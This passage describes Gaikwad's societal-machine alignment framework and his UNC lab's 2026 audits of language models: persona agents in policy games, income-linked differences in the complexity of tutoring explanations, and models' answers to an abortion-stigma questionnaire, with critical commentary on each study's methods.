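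Gaikwad builds the framework around five dimensions, with one system to illustrate each.

| Dimension | System | Problem | Evidence published separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive fairness | Farm Pulse | Farmers lack recourse in decisions about adapting to climate change | None under that name on his publication list |
| Incentive alignment | Boomerang | Raters gain little from honesty | Four experiments |
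| Cognitive alignment | Prototype Tasks | Workers and requesters understand a task differently | A comparison of results by seven requesters |
| Environmental alignment | Beyond Boundaries | Climate science often fails to reach the public | A short paper and exhibitions |
| Value alignment | Gobo | Users cannot see or change the filters on their feeds | A survey of 137 users |

Farm Pulse is the system closest to the theory. Substantive fairness and the capability approach are both concerned with whether people end up with real options, beyond receiving the same formal treatment. In his abstract, Gaikwad describes the system as giving at-risk farmers "restorative justice through recourse" in decisions about climate adaptation. In research on algorithms, recourse usually means that a person can find out what would change an unfavourable decision, or can challenge it. Restorative justice aims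 to repair the harm done to the person who suffered it.

Suppose a drought fund pays every village where satellites record too little rain. One farmer's crop fails, but the village's rainfall reading stays just above the cutoff, so the farmer gets nothing. With recourse, the farmer could see the reading, submit photographs of the field and ask for a new decision. If the fund then paid for the lost crop, it would also repair the harm.

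Gaikwad's abstract does not specify whether Farm Pulse worked like this. It also does not give the number of farmers who took part, the data behind the decisions, or any results. A convincing evaluation would need to show how many farmers challenged a decision, how many of those decisions changed, and whether the farmers were better off afterwards. It would also need to show who used the system, since farmers with more schooling or better phones might file most of the challenges.

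In *Beyond Boundaries*, a short 2020 paper, Gaikwad argues that neither scientific models nor artistic practice reaches a broad audience alone. He treats cameras and Earth observation satellites as complementary ways to perceive environmental change. The accompanying exhibition of his art, with subjects such as ancient glacier landscapes and India's Western Ghats mountains, appeared at an MIT gallery in 2018 and in the 2020 Ars Electronica festival.

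Gaikwad calls each system an "empirical testbed" for the theory. That description fits Boomerang and Prototype Tasks best, though their experiments date from 2016 and 2017, years before he completed the framework. The experiments support specific claims about ratings and task instructions, but they did not test whether a team that follows all five dimensions builds better systems than one that does not. The theory is a framework for now, and its value depends on whether it helps designers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

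Gobo also fits the framework awkwardly because it serves the preferences of one user at a time, while societal-machine alignment concerns a whole society. One person might use the politics rule to read opponents' posts, and another might add only accounts from their own side. The second person gets the feed they want, though this may do some harm to public debate. The abstract does not rank the dimensions or explain how to settle such conflicts.

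The last part of the dissertation connects the systems to government. By "AI for Policy" Gaikwad means using such systems to inform policy decisions, and by "Policy for AI" he means using policy to guide responsible AI development. Both phrases had already appeared in the title of the 2021 workshop's website, *AI for Policy and Policy for AI Research*. A study in that year's programme, which used smartphone locations to examine the effects of the 2017 Puebla earthquake in Mexico, illustrates both ideas. Officials could use such an analysis to decide where to send relief, which is AI for Policy. But location records can reveal where people live and whom they visit, so legislators might limit who may hold them and for how long, which is Policy for AI. Strict limits would, in turn, give officials less data for directing relief.

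Gaikwad demonstrates this relationship by applying his design language to real-world scenarios. A scenario can show that the framework is usable, but evidence of its influence would require a case in which officials changed a decision because of it. After moving to North Carolina, he continued to develop the idea and presented it at Stony Brook University as *Public Interest AI*.

### Designing with people and counting their votes

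Communities contributed more to the design of some of the five systems than others. Daemo's volunteers proposed features. Gobo's team studied what users needed and revised the tool over two years, but the team wrote the rules that users could adjust. The paper on Beyond Boundaries has a single author.

People with even a modest share in the design have influence that the voting-based system did not offer. Moral Machine visitors could not remove the victims' gender from the list of features or suggest that the city lower its speed limit. Farmers who help design a system can reject the question the designers started with. They might explain that they already get good forecasts and that their real trouble is the price traders pay after a bad harvest.

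Co-design also has drawbacks. The voting system drew on 1.3 million people, and anyone can check the formula that combined their answers. A design workshop may involve a few dozen people, the researchers usually choose whom to invite, and no formula shows how much each opinion counted. Talking to people also doesn't remove the need to combine their views. If farmers with wells and farmers without them want different things, somebody has to decide between them, and the losing side may find that decision harder to inspect than an average.

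## The Society-Centered AI Lab at UNC Chapel Hill, 2024–2026

### Appointment and teaching

Gaikwad joined the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) in the 2024–25 academic year, probably in autumn 2024. He was a teaching assistant at MIT in spring 2024, and his dissertation is dated that September. The UNC School of Data Science and Society's hiring notice, *School of Data Science and Society announces school's first faculty*, places the move after his doctorate but gives no exact date. His primary appointment is in data science, and he has a secondary one in computer science. He also lists a faculty role in the university's health informatics programme, a seat on the advisory council of its Parr Center for Ethics, and affiliations with centres in social work and public health.

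His largest course at UNC, Ethics of AI and Societal Decision Making, has 200 students. He also teaches research methods in socially responsible AI to 45 students and an advanced design course to 15. In 2026 he received the Tanner Award for Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching. Ramesh reported that the university chose that year's 27 teaching award winners from more than 1,000 nominations.

His Society-Centered AI Lab takes undergraduates, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Three of its recent papers test language models. On his page, he lists the one on abortion stigma under "Measurement Science for AI Alignment". The other two, on policy games and on explanations for students, have "AI Measurement Science" as a keyword. He does not define "measurement science" on his page, but all three papers use algorithmic audits. The researchers change one part of a language model's input,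 such as a student's family income, keep the rest the same, and measure how the output changes. Many of the inputs are personas, short descriptions of a person or role. His dissertation set the goal of societal-machine alignment but gave no way to measure it. Audits like these could provide part of that measurement.

### Four agents in a policy game

Some researchers simulate negotiations by having language models play the parties, each with its own persona. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether such agents follow their incentives or their assigned personas. They presented the work at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

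Each game has four players with two options each. An industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, a government regulates or doesn't, an activist campaigns or doesn't, and a citizen buys cheap or green products. A table gives every player's payoff for each of the 16 possible outcomes. Manoranjan and Gaikwad focus on two outcomes, the "green transition", in which all four players take the environmental option, and the "tragedy of the commons", in which none of them does.

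In one scenario, a trade embargo blocks the parts needed for clean production, and polluting becomes seven times more profitable than usual. Suppose the government doesn't regulate, the activist doesn't campaign and the citizen buys cheap products. An industrialist who switched to clean production would only lose money, so the industrialist keeps polluting. If none of the other three can gain by switching alone either, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, as in Feffer and colleagues' model of dishonest voters. In symbols, for every player *i* and every alternative action aᵢ, an equilibrium a* satisfies:

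uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and a*₋ᵢ is what the other three players do in a*. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Manoranjan and Gaikwad use it only to check whether the agents respond to their payoffs.

They wrote 53 scenarios with some help from GPT-5. In 41 of them, the green transition is an equilibrium and the tragedy is not; in the other 12, the reverse is true. The agents played with or without a persona, and either saw the payoff table or had to infer their incentives from the story. Four open models played every scenario five times under each of the four combinations. In each game, one model played all four roles in separate prompts, so no player knew what the others had chosen.

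With personas, the models almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference when the payoffs were hidden. When the models had no personas and could see the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached the tragedy equilibrium in most runs, but the other two never did.

| Model, without personas | Tragedy games, payoffs shown | Green games, payoffs hidden | Green games, payoffs shown |
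|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

*Share of runs that ended in an equilibrium, from Manoranjan and Gaikwad.*

The last column gives reason to doubt Manoranjan and Gaikwad's conclusion that Qwen follows payoffs once the persona is gone. An agent that followed payoffs would find the equilibrium in both kinds of game, but Qwen2.5-32B found it in only 16.6% of runs when the equilibrium was green. The model may have learned to associate game theory with selfish choices and made them whatever the payoff table showed. It may also have misread the table, which holds 64 numbers. Manoranjan and Gaikwad note that a table of this size may be too much for the models.

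The tragedy rate can also be zero when the industrialist pollutes. An equilibrium requires all four players to choose the matching action, so a single activist who always campaigns would keep the rate at zero. In one run, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a persona chose clean production during an economic crisis, citing reputation and future regulation. In another, with the payoffs visible, the same model and persona chose to pollute. That persona describes a manufacturer who prefers profit but knows that "repeated scandals could invite harsh regulation". An agent that takes this warning seriously is arguably considering a risk that the payoff table leaves out.

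Another weakness of the comparison is that removing the persona also added an instruction. According to an appendix, the prompt without a persona included an instruction to choose by Nash equilibrium reasoning. When the payoffs were visible, the prompt also included an instruction to find an equilibrium, apparently with or without a persona, so the problem is smaller in the condition that matters most. A cleaner test would give both groups the same instruction and change only the persona.

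The evidence that wording matters is stronger. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the personas, and a typical scenario produced more than two different outcomes across them, with a maximum of five. A ministry that simulated a carbon tax with a single set of prompts could therefore get a result that depended on the wording of the roles.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that they tested only models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in one-round games with two options per player, and that 12 tragedy scenarios is a small sample. The 60 runs in each of those conditions repeated the same 12 stories five times, at a setting that keeps a model's answers similar, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate cases would. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and it remains an open question whether the newer models their makers have since released would read the table better.

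### Explanations for different students

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), also presented at FAccT, used personas to describe the student asking for help, whereas the policy games used them to describe the agents. It examined whether a model changes its explanation of a science problem because of who the student is.

An Indian profile combined caste, income, type of college, location, school board, gender, disability and language of instruction. An American profile had race instead of caste and type of school instead of school board, and the language was always English. The researchers selected 100 of the roughly 5,000 possible combinations for each country. Four models then chose between explanations of different difficulty for each student and wrote their own. The problems came from a standard set of mathematics questions and India's entrance exam for engineering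 colleges.

To measure complexity, Gupta and colleagues averaged three readability formulas, which estimate the years of American schooling a reader needs. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, is:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The other two also use sentence and word length. A score of 8 corresponds to middle-school prose and 13 to a college text. None of the formulas measures whether an explanation is correct, complete or clear.

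Income had the most consistent effect. All four models gave more complex explanations to high-income students in both countries. On the entrance examination problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.11 for high-income Indian profiles and 10.68 for low-income ones. The American gap was wider, 11.23 against 10.62. Both gaps are small compared with the ordinary variation between explanations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random explanation for a high-income Indian student would be more complex than one for a low-income Indian student about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The largest income effect, 72% by the same calculation, came from Qwen2.5-32B when it chose between ready-made explanations.

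Three of the four models also gave simpler text to profiles that mentioned schooling in Hindi or a regional language, even though every prompt was in English. For GPT-4o, the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the mathematics problems, the most complex tenth of the explanations for Indian students all went to English-medium profiles.

Most models also wrote more simply for disabled students, though GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite. Caste and race had no significant effect in most comparisons, but GPT-4o-mini wrote more simply for students at historically Black colleges than for those at Ivy League universities. A college's name may therefore trigger some racial bias that the race label did not.

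The widest gap, between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, was 2.55 grade levels. Under the Flesch–Kincaid formula, adding six or seven words to each sentence would produce a difference of that size. Elsewhere in the paper, Gupta and colleagues report a gap of 2.62 to 2.64 between English-medium students and others at the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's elite engineering colleges. This is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 2.55, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

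Gupta and colleagues also conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that together they lower a student's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. If so, the penalty for one attribute should depend on the student's other attributes. Disability lowered the score by 1.06 grades for students from scheduled tribes and by 0.74 for students in the general category, which fits the claim. But it lowered the score by only 0.54 for students from scheduled castes, who are also disadvantaged, so the pattern is less regular than "compounding" suggests. A large total gap cannot prove compounding, because separate penalties also add up. Their finding that scores varied more as they added attributes cannot prove it either, because this would happen even if the attributes never interacted.

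### Is a simpler explanation worse?

Gupta and colleagues object that the models had no information about what a student knew and relied on social background instead. This objection is strongest for income, since a poor student with the same education has no obvious need for easier prose. It is weaker for type of college, because admission to an elite institute through a competitive examination is some evidence of ability. Simple wording is often good teaching, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a student who learned physics in Hindi may well prefer short English sentences. They did not measure learning and make no claim about which level of complexity is best.

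Two explanations from Qwen2.5-32B show both the harm and the limits of the measure. Both addressed a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating current. For a wealthy, able-bodied student at an elite institute, the model wrote at grade 18.66 and reached the answer. For a poor, disabled student from a scheduled tribe, it wrote at grade 8.42 and spent so long on basic concepts that it hit the experiment's length limit before finishing. The second student is worse off because the solution is missing, which a higher limit might have fixed without changing the style.

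Both explanations also make the same physics mistake by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The correct figure is about 173 because, with alternating current, the lamp and supply voltages peak at different times. The first explanation still gets the right angle because it never uses the incorrect voltage. A readability score cannot detect this kind of error, which matters more to a student than sentence length.

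Unlike two real students, two synthetic profiles can differ in a single word, so the researchers can attribute a consistent change in the output to that word. The method also avoids giving real students worse lessons for the sake of an experiment. However, it cannot show how often the problem occurs, because few students state their caste and family income when they ask a physics question. A school's software might add such details automatically, though, and a model might guess some of them from the way a student writes.

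Gupta and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because real systems may use more personal information. For ordinary chats, the results seem more likely to be overestimates, since most prompts contain far less about the student than these profiles did. The researchers also acknowledge that 100 profiles per country cannot cover every combination. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 now have successors, so the figures describe an earlier generation of tutors.

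### A questionnaire about abortion stigma

An audit of explanations can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not which treatment fits either group better. Another study Gaikwad lists, written with four coauthors, had human answers for comparison. It used an established questionnaire on the stigma women feel after an abortion, covering isolation, self-judgment, condemnation by the community and worries about being judged.

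The team created 627 personas, matching the number of women in the original American sample, and varied their age, race, religion, education and reproductive history. Five models filled in the questionnaire for each persona: GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-20B, a small Gemma model, and two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

All five models overestimated how much the women worried about other people's judgment. This was the highest of the four scores for most of the models but the lowest among the real women. In the original survey, Black women scored 0.40 points lower on these worries than white women with similar characteristics. Four of the models instead gave Black personas scores 0.05 to 0.18 points higher than white ones, and the smaller Llama model showed no difference.

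The results on secrecy are even more one-sided. When asked whether they had withheld information about the abortion from someone close to them, 36% of the real women answered "never", but the models gave that answer for none of the personas. The models also rarely answered "many times", and mostly answered "once" or "more than once". The method may explain part of this, because a model that gives the most likely answer for each persona will leave out minority answers even if it can estimate fairly well how common they are.

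The study first appeared in December 2025, and the team later revised it substantially. The early version concluded that the models lack a coherent understanding of stigma. The revision more narrowly presents the questionnaire as a way for designers to check whether a model's answers fit together as human answers do, a property the team calls behavioral coherence. This narrower claim strengthens the work, because a questionnaire can test whether answers are consistent but not whether a model understands stigma. The revision also adds a review by five experts in reproductive health, who stressed that advice about telling others depends on the safety of the relationship, the legal risks and whom the person trusts.

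The team recognises that the survey covered only the United States. The published data also gave the share of women in each group but not how the groups overlapped, so the team had to combine characteristics at random. As a result, the personas cannot represent real combinations of, say, age, religion and education. The survey was also published in 2013, nine years before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Women today may worry more about judgment, so some of the models' apparent error could reflect newer conditions. Filling in a form for an imagined woman is also different from advising a real one. A model that predicts secrecy may still encourage someone to talk to a friend, and only a test of actual conversations would show whether it does.

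### Views on rules for AI

Gaikwad is the last author on all three papers, the usual position for the head of a lab. The papers' recommendations are the clearest recent statement of his views on governance, though he shares them with his coauthors. Manoranjan and Gaikwad want developers to document the personas and payoffs in a simulation, test several versions, and stop presenting the results as neutral predictions. They also question whether agents that maximise payoffs are suitable for public disputes, and suggest deliberative methods. Gupta and colleagues call for audits of educational systems before they go into use. They also recommend that tutors offer explanations at several levels and let students choose, so that the tutors would not have to guess the right level from a profile.

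The early version of the stigma study discussed legislation more directly. It welcomed laws in Illinois and Nevada that restrict the use of AI in therapy, and a California law on catastrophic harms, but criticised them for overlooking people who turn to ordinary chatbots for emotional support. It called for developers to classify such reliance as a high risk in the safety documents they publish with each model. It did not estimate the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI.
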